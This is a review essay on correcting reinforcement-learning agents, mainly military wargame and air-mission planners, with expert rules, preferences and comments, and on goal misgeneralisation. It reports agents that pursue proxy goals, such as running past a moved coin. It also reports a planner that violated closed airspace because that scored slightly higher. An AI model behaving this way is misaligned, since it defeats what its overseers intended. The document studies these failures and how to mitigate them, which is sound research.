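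Even 22 tokens allow many meaningless sentences. A mask lists the tokens that may come next and gives all others a probability of 0. The first version enforced grammar, for example by requiring a number after a word for a unit. The agent then wrote grammatical orders to companies that the enemy had already destroyed, so Möbius and colleagues extended the mask to exclude unavailable units. Such a mask guarantees that an order is possible, but not that an officer would approve of it. For fixed boundaries such as no-go areas, the researchers suggest changing the simulation itself, so that "Do not go through the village" becomes a rule of the game.

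The scripts that carry out the agent's orders also contain expert knowledge. When the agent orders a company to attack, a script written with military advice determines how the company attacks. Some of the sound tactical behaviour in ReLeGSim therefore comes from the scripts and would appear even with an untrained agent.

### One policy, two priorities

The objective has to be part of the agent's observations because the reward changes with it. Suppose the agent earns 30 points for winning. It loses 1 point per turn under the objective "attack as quickly as possible", and 10 points per lost company under "as few own losses as possible". A fast attack takes 10 turns and loses 4 companies, and a careful one takes 20 turns and loses 1.

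| Objective | Fast attack | Careful attack |
|---|---|---|
| As quickly as possible | 20 | 10 |
| As few own losses as possible | −10 | 20 |
| Average | 5 | 15 |

If the two objectives are equally common and the agent cannot tell which one applies, it should always attack carefully, for an average of 15 points. An agent that receives the objective can choose the better attack each time and earn 20. Training therefore favors a policy that depends on the words, because it earns 5 more points on average.

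Möbius and colleagues trained their agent for a billion simulation steps, which took seven days on one server with two graphics cards. Early in training, the objective stayed the same and the agent received extra rewards to help it learn. Later, the program drew objectives at random and, when several applied at once, used a weighted sum of their rewards. An agent trained with three priorities learned more slowly at first than one with a single priority, but eventually did better. Möbius and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of strategies it had tried.

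The main result is a demonstration in which the same policy moved its companies differently under the two priorities, rushing under one and limiting losses under the other. The paper adds that limiting losses was usually the better strategy anyway. It illustrates the difference with pictures of the companies' movements, but does not report how often the agent complied, or how many companies it lost and how long it took under each priority.

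They also did not test instructions that were absent from training. With only a few priorities, the agent can treat each sentence as a label that could be replaced by a number. An agent that had learned only labels would be unable to interpret "keep losses low, but hurry", even if it had been trained on both objectives separately. Researchers could test whether the agent uses the meaning of the sentences by rewording the objectives or replacing them with random numbers, as Wang and colleagues did with their robots' constraints.

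These objectives are commands rather than corrections. An operator who sees the agent lose too many companies can correct it by switching to the other priority, but only if the designers have already written a reward that addresses that complaint.

### A language model in the commander's place

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026) tested a similar design with more measurements, although a language model gave all the instructions. The study trained a squad of five computer-controlled fighters that shared one policy. Every five seconds, the language model Mistral 7B received a few facts about the fight, such as each side's health and the distance to the opponent. It answered with a number from 0 to 3, which stood for surround, attack, flank or retreat. The number became part of every fighter's observations.

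The fighters had learned what the numbers meant through small extra rewards. For each training episode, the program drew a tactic at random and rewarded behaviour that fitted it. In the first attempt, training went wrong after about 1.6 million steps. The reward for retreating grew with distance from the opponent, and one of the scripted opponents also tended to keep its distance, so both sides backed away and the squad collected reward without fighting. Nair and Karim halved most of the extra rewards and stopped assigning "retreat" against that opponent and one other.

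They then compared the guided squad with one trained and tested without tactics, in 100 fights against each of three scripted opponents.

| Opponent | Wins without guidance | Wins with guidance | Average length without guidance | Average length with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges at the nearest fighter | 8% | 8% | 77.7 s | 66.5 s |
| Keeps its distance | 90% | 93% | 78.3 s | 70.5 s |
| Switches between tactics | 11% | 24% | 104.1 s | 105.8 s |

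The win rate more than doubled against the opponent that switches tactics, but the language model was not adapting to that opponent. It chose "surround" in 83.8% of its 2,430 decisions, about as often against one opponent as another. This tactic happened to suit two opponents but was a poor response to one that charges. Nair and Karim acknowledge that a squad always told to surround might have done equally well, but they did not test one.

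The guided squad had also trained with different rewards, so some of the gain may come from its training. The model might have chosen better if its input had described how the opponent was behaving, and a stronger model might also choose better. The squad faced the same three types of opponent as in training, so the results do not show how it would cope with a new type.

### Scripted experts

Experts can also write a program that does what they would do. In 2022, Möbius and colleagues tried starting ReLeGSim's training with recordings of scripted behaviour. The agent improved faster at first but then stuck to the scripted behaviour, so they abandoned the idea. Möbius, Fischer and colleagues returned to it in *Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), using guidance that fades.

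Their training has 12 levels of difficulty. In the first three, a rule-based agent that follows military tactics and doctrine runs in the background and proposes an action at every step. The learner maximises its ordinary objective plus a term for agreeing with the script:

J = J_RL + β E[ log π(a_rule | s) ]

Here a_rule is the script's action in state s, and π is the learner's policy. The logarithm is −0.69 if the policy gives that action a probability of 0.5 and −0.11 if the probability is 0.9, so the learner gains by making the action more likely. The weight β usually starts at 2 and falls to 0 over 40 million steps.

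The guided learner needed about a third as many steps as an unguided one to reach the highest level in the comparison. In the level with enemy units, the script won only 45% of its battles, but the learner it guided still needed less than half as many steps as an unguided one. Results were worse when the guidance faded over 300 million steps than when it faded over 100 million. A larger β helped early in training, but a smaller one led to more wins later.

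As with the fading advice in Frogger, the learner can drop any doctrinal behavior that does not help it win once β reaches 0. Möbius and colleagues suggest that the method makes agents aware of rules of engagement, but they measured only win rates, not whether the trained agent still followed the scripts' doctrine.

### After-action review

The experts behind these scripts had to anticipate what the agent would face. Military trainers usually discuss an exercise afterwards instead. The US Army developed a procedure for this, the after-action review, in the 1970s. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for people who assess trained agents.

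A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objectives. The assessor then watches the agent play a few rounds at a time and answers the same questions after each group of rounds:

- What do you think should happen next? (The assessor answers this before watching.)
- What actually happened?
- Why did it happen?
- Would you allow the agent to make these decisions on your behalf?
- What changes would you make to its decisions?

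Assessors also use cards to note anything good, bad or interesting, and they receive a diagram of the moves the agent considered and the results it predicted.

The answers are more informative than a bare "that was bad". The assessor's expectation shows what the agent should have done, and the account of events shows which part of the run the criticism is about. The diagram can also change what the expert should correct. If the vehicle drove through the village because it wrongly predicted a shorter journey, the expert should correct the prediction, but if the prediction was right, the vehicle's reward needs to change.

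Dodge and colleagues first tried the procedure with 11 students who knew strategy games but had not taken courses in AI. The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II. Most participants said the questions kept their thinking organised. All of them judged the agent's decisions at some point and gave reasons. One blamed a defeat on "misinvestment in the top row", a fairly precise diagnosis of where the agent had spent its resources.

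The study had no comparison group that went without the questions, and none of the answers were used in training, so it does not show whether such reviews produce better corrections. The Army's procedure includes a discussion of the relevant doctrine, but the version for agents has no separate step for it. Designers who wanted to correct a wargame agent this way would probably have to restore that step.

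### When experts cannot say what is wrong

*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) notes that fast-jet pilots know good handling when they see it but cannot directly explain why it is good. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask only which of two simulated flights is better, and use a program to work out readable rules from the answers.

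The program first gives each flight i a score gᵢ that fits the comparisons as well as possible. It assumes that an evaluator prefers flight j to flight i with this probability:

P(j preferred to i) = 1 / (1 + exp(gᵢ − gⱼ))

It then builds a reward tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a time step in a flight, such as whether the jet is below a certain altitude. The answers place each step in one of the tree's final categories, called leaves. The program calculates each leaf's reward by dividing every flight's score equally among its time steps, then averaging the shares of all the steps in that leaf.

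For example, suppose two flights last 20 steps each. The better one scores −20, or −1 per step, and the worse one scores −60, or −3 per step. The better flight spends 1 step below the safe altitude and the worse one spends 9. The leaf for low altitude then gets a reward of (1 × −1 + 9 × −3) / 10 = −2.8, and the leaf for all other moments gets (19 × −1 + 11 × −3) / 30 ≈ −1.7. The agent learns to stay high without being told to. The 11 harmless steps of the worse flight also lower the reward for flying at a safe altitude, and the program needs more comparisons to correct that.

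The program adds questions that help the tree predict the comparisons, then removes those that contribute little. The agent trains on the finished tree and produces new flights for comparison, and the cycle repeats. In the experiments, 1,000 comparisons of 200 flights produced trees with about 20 leaves, small enough for a person to read.

Bewley and colleagues tested agents on three tasks: following another jet, chasing it, and approaching a runway. They scored the agents on a scale where 0 matches an agent trained on the true reward and 1 matches random flying. With reward trees, the median scores were 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05. With neural-network reward models, which people cannot read, they were 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01. Using a readable model therefore made the agents perform slightly worse. In the chase, the best agent trained with a tree dropped below the safe altitude in 8 of 500 flights.

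A formula produced all the preferences, and no pilot took part. The program that learned from these preferences used 30 measurements, which included everything in the formula. The method still worked when about 20% of the preferences were wrong, which is encouraging, but a pilot might care about something that none of the 30 measurements covers.

The altitude limit is also a case where a written rule is better. The program needed many comparisons to learn what an expert could have written in a few words, and the agent still broke the limit in 1.6% of flights. Bewley and colleagues assume that no expertise can be put into words, but only to see how far the method can go. They expect real applications to combine it with rules written by experts. A readable tree would make this easier, because a pilot could look for leaves that seem wrong and object to them in words.

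### Limits on air missions

When commanders can state a rule exactly, the obvious approach is to impose it on the agent as a constraint. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to train an agent under such constraints. The agent makes one decision per mission, choosing a complete plan from 8,640 combinations, and a commercial wargame simulator plays it out. One option is not to fly.

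A mission violates the limits if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive, if a surviving aircraft returns with less than 15% of its fuel, or if one enters closed airspace. The researchers wrote all three limits as formal numerical constraints. The agent received no free text or expert comments.

Each learner trained on 8,000 simulated missions in five scenarios, and the researchers repeated the training three times. They tested each trained policy on 200 new versions of each scenario, with the positions of targets and defences shifted. The test does not show how the policies would perform in scenarios they had not trained on.

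The table gives the number of test missions with a violation. The recommended plan is the one with the highest probability under the policy, and a sampled plan is drawn at random according to the policy's probabilities. Reward and the share of missions without an attack are for recommended plans.

| Planner | Violations, recommended plan | Violations, sampled plan | Reward | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
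| PPO, trained without constraints | 1,325 of 3,000 | 1,286 of 3,000 | 0.686 | 0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12 of 3,000 | 174 of 3,000 | 0.581 | 26.7% |
| FOCOPS | 12 of 3,000 | 87 of 3,000 | 0.500 | 46.7% |
| HardNet-PPO | 16 of 3,000 | 19 of 3,000 | 0.574 | 26.3% |
| Fixed "doctrinal" rule | 313 of 1,000 | – | 0.488 | 0.4% |
| Always stand down | 0 of 1,000 | – | 0.340 | 100% |

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, behaved much like the vehicle in the village. Of its 1,325 violations, 1,000 were entries into closed airspace. Its reward did not account for closed airspace, and routes through it scored slightly higher than the open ones the learners found. In one scenario, staying out lowered the score by only about 0.035 points, but PPO flew through in every test mission.

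PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS both limit the average violation rate with an adaptive multiplier. Bagci and colleagues propose HardNet-PPO, which instead removes risky plans from the policy's choices. A group of classifiers predicts each plan's chance of a violation, and the policy can use a plan only if the highest prediction is low enough. This explains why its sampled plans were nearly as safe as its recommended ones, which matters if a planner wants to offer a commander several options.

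Bagci and colleagues state that the "doctrinal" rule does not represent the doctrine of any force. They wrote it for an earlier set of scenarios and did not adapt it, while the learners had trained on the test scenarios. The rule's 313 violations therefore don't show that doctrine is worse than learning. Its fixed plan suited some scenarios and not others, with violations ranging from none in 200 missions in one scenario to 194 in another.

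The learners may not be much more flexible. Each of the 105 tests ran one policy on 200 versions of one scenario, and in 72 of them the policy recommended the same plan for every version. These policies seem to have learned which plan suits each scenario rather than how to respond to a particular layout.

The average violation rate can also be low when one scenario is dangerous, as in the earlier example of two villages that share one budget. Bagci and colleagues allowed a policy to violate the limits in at most 5% of missions. One policy trained with another constrained method did so in 3.4% of its test missions overall, but all of these violations were in one scenario, where the rate was 17%.

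The constrained learners had few violations partly because they stood down from some missions, which never violates a limit. In two scenarios they rarely found a better option, although plans existed that destroyed targets without violations. It takes 59 missions without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a plan violates the limits at most 5% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. During training, each violation stopped HardNet-PPO from trying unproven plans in that scenario for about 20 missions, so in some runs it never collected that evidence. Designers could allow more violations during training, since simulated ones harm nobody.

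An attack without violations may still achieve nothing. In one scenario, a HardNet-PPO policy recommended sending the aircraft out in all 200 test missions, but it broke no limits and destroyed no targets. Bagci and colleagues recommend reporting violations together with how often the agent attacks and what it achieves.

### Free comments from experts

None of these studies let an expert watch a trained combat agent and write freely about what it did wrong. *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a system for StarCraft II, comes closer because it lets players talk to a language model during a game. The model adjusts a behaviour tree, a hand-written program that chooses actions according to conditions. In one game, a player asked for an army of flying units and later remarked, "I think we should also produce some ground army, right?" This remark is a correction, unlike the objectives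 in ReLeGSim, and the model responded by advising the player to keep a small ground force.

Twelve players, from novices to grandmasters, each played three games with the system and three without it against the game's built-in opponent. Ma and colleagues report that the system improved players' decisions and that novices gained most. The researchers themselves rated how well the system followed instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The system has no policy trained by reinforcement learning, and its language model does not learn from the remarks. The study shows that a language model can turn spoken remarks into changes of strategy during a game, but not that an agent can learn from them.

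A brief search found no study that used experts' free-text comments to correct a trained combat agent and then tested the agent in unfamiliar scenarios. One may well exist, especially since armed forces do not publish all their research. ReLeGSim has part of what such a study would need, because it can generate random scenarios and build maps from real terrain. Its researchers would still have to let experts write outside the fixed vocabulary and count how often the agent followed their comments on maps it had never seen.

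## Why a correction can carry over too little or too far

An expert corrects a wargame agent on the map at hand, but usually cares more about what it does on later ones. An agent undergeneralises if it fails to apply the correction where the expert would want it, and overgeneralises if it applies the correction where the expert would not. After "do not go through the village", the next situation may be new in several ways:

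- The wording may change. Another officer writes "keep out of the hamlet", and the agent has to treat this as the same order. Yang and colleagues' agent in HazardWorld coped with new wordings of constraints it had trained on.
- The map may change, with other distances or other symbols.
- The task may change, for instance from reaching an objective to delivering medicine quickly.
- The opponent may change. An enemy that used to stay away from the detour may now guard it.
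- The case may fall under the reason for the correction but not under its words, as when the route crosses the grounds of a hospital in open country.

Success with one kind of novelty is little evidence about the others. An agent that understands "hamlet" may still drive through the hospital grounds.

### When the penalty is too small

Suppose the designers set a penalty of 2 points per village step. On the original map, the village road then returns 4 and the detour 6, so the agent takes the detour. On a new map, the village road still returns 4, but the detour takes 16 steps and returns 10 − 16 × 0.5 = 2. The agent drives through the village again, although it has learned the penalty perfectly. To make the agent prefer the detour, the penalty per village step must exceed 1 on the first map and 3 on the second.

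A new task or opponent can have the same effect even if the map stays the same. If the mission is urgent and the penalty is 1.5 points per step, the village road returns 10 − 6 − 4 = 0 and the detour returns 10 − 12 = −2. If an enemy guards the detour and reduces the vehicle's score by 3 points on average, the detour returns 3, less than the road's 4.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example for programs that infer rules from an expert's behaviour. The shortest path earns 10 points and the second shortest earns 9, but the expert always takes the second. A program can infer either a penalty of slightly more than 1, say 1.1, on the shortest path or a ban on some place along it. Both rules lead to the same behaviour here. In a new environment where the second path earns only 8.8, an agent with the penalty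 takes the shortest path, which earns 8.9 after the penalty, while an agent with the ban still avoids it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that constraints inferred from one simulated robot also worked for robots with a different body or reward.

A ban applies no matter how long the detour is, which is right only if the expert meant it absolutely. A commander who wrote the sentence when the detour added four steps might prefer a careful drive through the village to a detour of 60 steps, which would return −20. The sentence sets no limit on the delay, so the designers have to ask the commander how much is acceptable.

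### When the agent has learned the wrong feature

Suppose every training map draws villages as clusters of grey squares, and the agent has learned to avoid grey squares. A new map draws villages as black outlines. The agent predicts no penalty for driving through a village on this map, so it drives through one.

Even a penalty of 1,000 points per step would not keep the agent off the road, because it does not connect black outlines with losing points. A constraint would also fail if its cost function had learned from the same grey squares. To tell whether the fault lies in the penalty's size or in the concept the agent learned, designers can raise the penalty, retrain the agent on the old maps and try the new map again. If the agent now takes the detour, the penalty was too small; otherwise, it has probably learned the wrong concept.

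The same agent might also avoid a car park because it is grey on the new map, so one wrong concept can make a correction carry over both too little and too far.

### Many rules fit the same corrections

Nothing in the corrected cases showed the agent that the colour was irrelevant. Any finite set of examples fits many rules. Suppose the agent describes each square by five yes-or-no features: whether it is in a village, grey, on a road, near a river, and in the left half of the map. This gives 2⁵ = 32 kinds of square. If the expert's corrections establish whether two kinds are allowed, each of the other 30 could still be allowed or forbidden, which leaves 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible rules. More corrections reduce that number, but as long as every village in training is grey and nothing else is, no number of corrections can show whether the rule depends on a square being in a village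 or being grey.

Programs that infer constraints need some way to choose among the possible rules. Liu and colleagues show three different forbidden areas that explain the same expert path equally well. One common remedy is to choose the smallest set of forbidden squares that explains the expert's behaviour. In the village, closing a single square of the road is enough to explain the detour, so the program would forbid only that square and the agent could still use every other street.

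*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a related result. If the inferred reward may depend on anything, it does not generalise to all slightly different environments and arbitrary constraints. Suitably restricting the kinds of reward that can be inferred solves this problem.

The argument for language is that a sentence supplies such a restriction. Once the agent is restricted to the village feature, the 32 kinds of square fall into two groups, those inside a village and those outside. One forbidden square from inside and one permitted square from outside are then enough to determine the whole rule.

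Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, tested this idea with a simulated robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Their program learns a reward from demonstrations paired with sentences such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o first marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene matter for the sentence. Training then adds this term to the usual error:

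L_mask = E Σ (1 − m_j) | r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s) |

Here m_j is 1 if the number j matters and 0 if not, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the scene s after the program adds random noise to that number. Training therefore penalizes the reward model whenever an irrelevant detail changes its output. A model that received the sentence only as an input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

The researchers also tried incomplete commands, such as "Stay away" without an object. GPT-5 compared each demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the arm was avoiding, and its suggestions included the right command 76.4% of the time. Behaviour and language can thus each clarify the other. However, a program generated the sentences from known preferences, so each complete sentence named exactly the features that mattered. People's corrections name those features less reliably.

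### What the words leave open

Suppose an expert writes "do not go through the village" to protect civilians. Even an agent that identifies villages correctly may not do what the expert wants.

| Place on the route | Do the words apply? | Does the reason apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabited village | Yes | Yes |
| Evacuated village | Yes | No |
| Hospital in open country | No | Yes |
| Empty barn | No | No |

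An agent that follows the correction literally overgeneralises by detouring around the evacuated village and undergeneralises by driving through the hospital grounds, even though it has understood every word.

An agent that follows the reason behind the correction gets both cases right, but the sentence does not include the reason. The expert may have been worried about an ambush in narrow streets. In that case, the hospital grounds may be harmless, and the evacuated village may be as dangerous as before. A language model would probably guess that the expert was worried about civilians, which is sensible but could be wrong.

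The expert could add "because villages hold civilians". The agent would then have to judge whether a village is empty, and some commanders would rather keep the cruder rule. An unnecessary detour loses 2 points on the original map, while mistaking an inhabited village for an empty one could kill civilians. *Building Better Rules and Finding Shallow Alignment in AI Agents* (Henderson, 2025) discusses how to check written rules for ambiguities, much as programmers use software to check code. Such a check could prompt the expert to say what should happen at an empty village, provided someone thinks of the case.

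### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent acts capably in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. They define it as a case where the agent earns little of the intended reward but behaves as if it were pursuing a different one. A vehicle that drives skilfully through a village with a black outline fits this definition.

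*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the training objective itself fails to capture what people want. If the expert meant an absolute ban, the long detour is a case of misspecification, because the designers set the penalty too low. The map symbol is a case of misgeneralisation, because the penalty applied to villages but the agent learned to avoid grey squares.

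In the best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

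More varied training helps. The CoinRun agent did much better when 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to correct an agent's goal. Suppose 1 training map in 100 draws its village as a black outline. An agent that avoids only grey squares takes the road on that map and scores 4 points, when the detour would have scored 6. This 2-point loss lowers its average by only 0.02 points per map, so training that stops within 0.02 points of the best possible average may leave the mistake in place. In two of their three grid-world tasks, ordinary training produced the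 wrong goal until about 10% of the levels required different behaviour for the right and wrong goals. In the third, 1% was enough.

One remedy is to train more often on levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. The map with the black outline would then come up far more often than once in 100. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned to go to the cheese even when only 1% of levels had it elsewhere. In a task with keys and chests, however, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The approach also requires a correct reward on the unusual levels, so somebody must already have marked the black outlines as villages.

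It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem.

Brown and Young also trained most of the agents on a second goal after the first. The agents continued to value features of the first goal, even when these had no part in the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second goal's new features. This matters for corrections because they usually come after the agent has learned its task. If the agent already avoids narrow streets and every village in the corrections has narrow streets, it may learn little about villages. The agents in the experiment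 had objects to find, so the same may not hold for things to avoid.

### Feedback against a wrong goal

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to correct such an agent with feedback from a language model. A simulated mouse earns 10 points for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is always in a region at the upper right, but in the test it can be anywhere. They varied the size of the training region. At size 1, the cheese is always in the same corner.

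The researchers first trained the mouse on the ordinary reward for two thirds of its 75 million steps. They then showed GPT-4 Turbo some of its runs and asked how the training might fail to generalise. In 80% of their queries, the response included the problem that the mouse could not tell the cheese from its location. GPT-4 Turbo suggested varying the location, so the researchers ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs, and they trained a reward model on its choices. They then finished training the mouse in the original mazes, using this reward model instead of the ordinary reward.

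The mouse then earned more in the test than one trained only on the ordinary reward at seven of the ten region sizes, and about the same at the other three. The improvement was largest at size 4. There was none at size 1, because going to the corner and going to the cheese were the same behaviour in every training maze. When the researchers gave the two rewards equal weight, there was no improvement at sizes below 4.

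GPT-4 was right 77% of the time when judging whether a path reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing, but could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. A supervisor therefore doesn't have to be able to do the task. But the mouse was trained on choices between runs, and no person wrote any of that feedback. The researchers also assumed that the mouse could not train in the more varied mazes, which would be the obvious solution where possible.

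The result at size 1 suggests a difficulty for human experts too. An agent with the wrong goal may behave perfectly on every training map, which gives an expert nothing to correct. Someone has to put the agent on a map where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) studies an alternative in which the agent asks a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which it must first recognise as unfamiliar. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on levels where the coin was elsewhere, without any reward information on those levels.

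### Keeping a comment within its scope

Overgeneralisation is easiest to see in language models, because users often write comments that apply only in some contexts. An example from Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, is "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". A model that stops using emojis altogether has followed the comment too widely. Their method, C3PO, turns one such comment into three sets of requests. For a comment asking for code without explanations in answer to specific Python questions, the sets might contain:

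- In scope: "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- Near scope: "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?", which mentions Python but does not ask for code.
- Out of scope: "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

GPT-4 writes the first two sets, and the third comes from an existing collection. The model being corrected answers every request as it normally would. It also revises its in-scope answers to follow the comment. Training then minimises the sum of three errors:

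L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near scope)

The first term uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the revised answers more likely relative to the originals. The other two terms train the model to reproduce its original answers, so that it changes as little as possible where the comment does not apply. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these two terms.

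Stephan and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using 100 comments, half written by them and half by GPT-4. In the table, adherence measures how much better the model follows a comment than before, with a maximum of 1. Unwanted change measures how much its behaviour shifts on near-scope and out-of-scope requests, and is ideally 0.

| Method | Adherence in scope | Unwanted change |
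|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Comment in the prompt, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Imitation of revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Imitation of revised answers and of original answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope requests only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

C3PO made the model follow the comments somewhat less closely than the prompt did, but it removed 70% of the unwanted change. A stricter version, which also tried to preserve the probabilities of the words the model had not chosen, made the model follow the comments less well. The researchers also trained the model separately on each of two comments and added the resulting changes together. Over ten such pairs, the combined model followed both comments almost as well as it had followed each alone.

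The test requests were new, but they came from the same categories as the training requests. GPT-4 decided what was in scope and also judged most of the answers, so the scores could look good even if it misunderstood where a comment applied. Current models would probably be better at recognising from the prompt alone when a comment applies.

Much of the later work, such as Song and colleagues' self-distillation and *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), trains models on comments about single answers. A comment on one answer does not specify which other requests it should affect. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with critiques as input may learn to follow any critique, even a wrong one.

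C3PO has no direct equivalent for wargame agents, but designers could build the same three sets from maps. Routes through inhabited villages would be in scope, a road past an empty barn would be near scope, and open desert would be out of scope. The evacuated village and the hospital are harder to place, and the expert would have to assign them to a set before training began.

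## Tests of corrections in new tasks and scenes

The HazardWorld agents faced new maps and wordings, the air-mission planners shifted versions of known scenarios, and the models trained with C3PO new requests of familiar kinds. Other experiments have tested agents in situations less like those in which they received feedback. In most of these, policies trained by reinforcement learning received feedback from a program or a language model, while people corrected robots that had learned by imitation or ran programs written by a language model. An expert who corrects a wargame agent needs evidence about both human corrections and policies trained by reinforcement learning, but no experiment described here provides both.

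### Automatic feedback in BabyAI

In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) trained agents in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent sees only part of its surroundings and must follow an instruction such as "pick up the yellow box". A program generated the feedback from templates. Rule feedback gave the reason an action had no effect, such as a wall in the way. Task feedback confirmed that the agent had completed part of its task.

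The agents learned offline from a fixed set of recordings of a random policy, so few recordings on the harder levels contained a success. The network, a variant of the Decision Transformer, learns to predict the next recorded action from the history of a run and, normally, either the instruction or the return the agent should aim for. McCallum and colleagues added the feedback to this input or used it in place of the instruction or return. They class the method as offline reinforcement learning, but the version conditioned only on feedback receives no reward, so it resembles a feedback-conditioned policy more than an agent that learns from penalties.

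The researchers kept some situations out of training. For example, the agents had seen yellow objects and boxes, but never a yellow box as the goal. They had also never started in the top left of a room, looked for a goal described as "on your right", or entered a room smaller than 8 by 8 squares. The score was the share of each task's stages that an agent completed.

In these new situations, agents trained on feedback alone scored 4.96 percentage points higher than agents trained on the instruction alone, and 2.33 points higher than agents trained on returns alone, when they received no feedback during the test. Supplying feedback during the test lowered their score by 4.99 points, eliminating their advantage over the instruction-only agents. The researchers suspect that the test messages followed a different pattern from those in the training recordings. Without feedback during the test,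 agents trained on both the instruction and task feedback scored 2.15 points lower than the instruction-only agents, but continuing the feedback raised their score by 3.79 points.

An expert who cannot watch every mission would want a gain that lasts without further feedback, but this one is hard to interpret. During the test, the feedback-only agents received neither feedback nor an instruction, so they could not know which object to fetch. They probably scored by doing things that help in many tasks, such as approaching objects and picking them up. If that was enough to beat agents that had the instruction, those agents had learned to make little use of it.

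A follow-up found much larger gains with better recordings. In *FOSSIL*, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) recorded a planner that could do each task. In about two thirds of the recordings, they replaced some of its moves with random ones, so that it had to recover. A program again generated comments from templates. The agents learned by imitation. The table shows how often agents trained on the same mixture of good and flawed recordings completed tasks that included something new.

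| What was new | No feedback | Feedback in words | Numerical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of colour and shape | 15.1% | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| Colour of the goal | 14.1% | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| Location of the goal | 2.8% | 13.8% | 19.7% |
| More complex sequences of instructions | 44.4% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Room layout | 75.1% | 80.9% | 80.6% |
| Number of obstacles | 83.1% | 88.3% | 87.3% |

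Comments and numerical rewards worked about equally well, except with new locations and sequences, where the rewards worked better. The researchers suspect that the agents had trouble connecting words such as "left" with what they saw. The same rules produced both the comments and the rewards, so the comments could add little information. A human expert's comments are most useful when they mention something the designers have not yet expressed as a number, a case this experiment could not test.

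These agents also received feedback during the test. When the researchers withheld it or replaced it with random English sentences, agents trained on language feedback performed far worse. Agents that had also received rewards and learned to predict the next comment kept 70–80% of their performance. A wargame agent that depended on feedback as the first group did would avoid villages only while an officer kept commenting.

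### Varied wording and unfamiliar tasks

Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also trained Decision Transformers offline, in four simulated environments. A program compared each action with an expert agent's, then commented on the last action, for example "You have gone to the wrong direction", and recommended the next one. GPT-4 reworded the program's template sentences in many ways.

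On tasks from training, the average score was 37.95% without language, 47.81% with both kinds of comment in a single wording, and 57.95% with varied wordings. Adding the comments and varying their wording each raised the score by about 10 percentage points. Each agent then received 5, 10 or 20 recordings of a task it had not trained on. In one environment, agents that had learned to clean objects and put them away had to heat them. Agents that had trained with both kinds of comment did about as well after 5 or 10 recordings as the others did after 20.

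During these tests, GPT-4 commented on the agent's behaviour and could see what the expert agent would do next. An agent that is repeatedly told the right answer has much less to work out on a new task. Without any comments, the agents trained on varied language did about as well as agents trained without language, and better in some environments. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on continued comments. Misleading comments did less damage than in *FOSSIL*, since agents that received them still roughly matched those trained without language.

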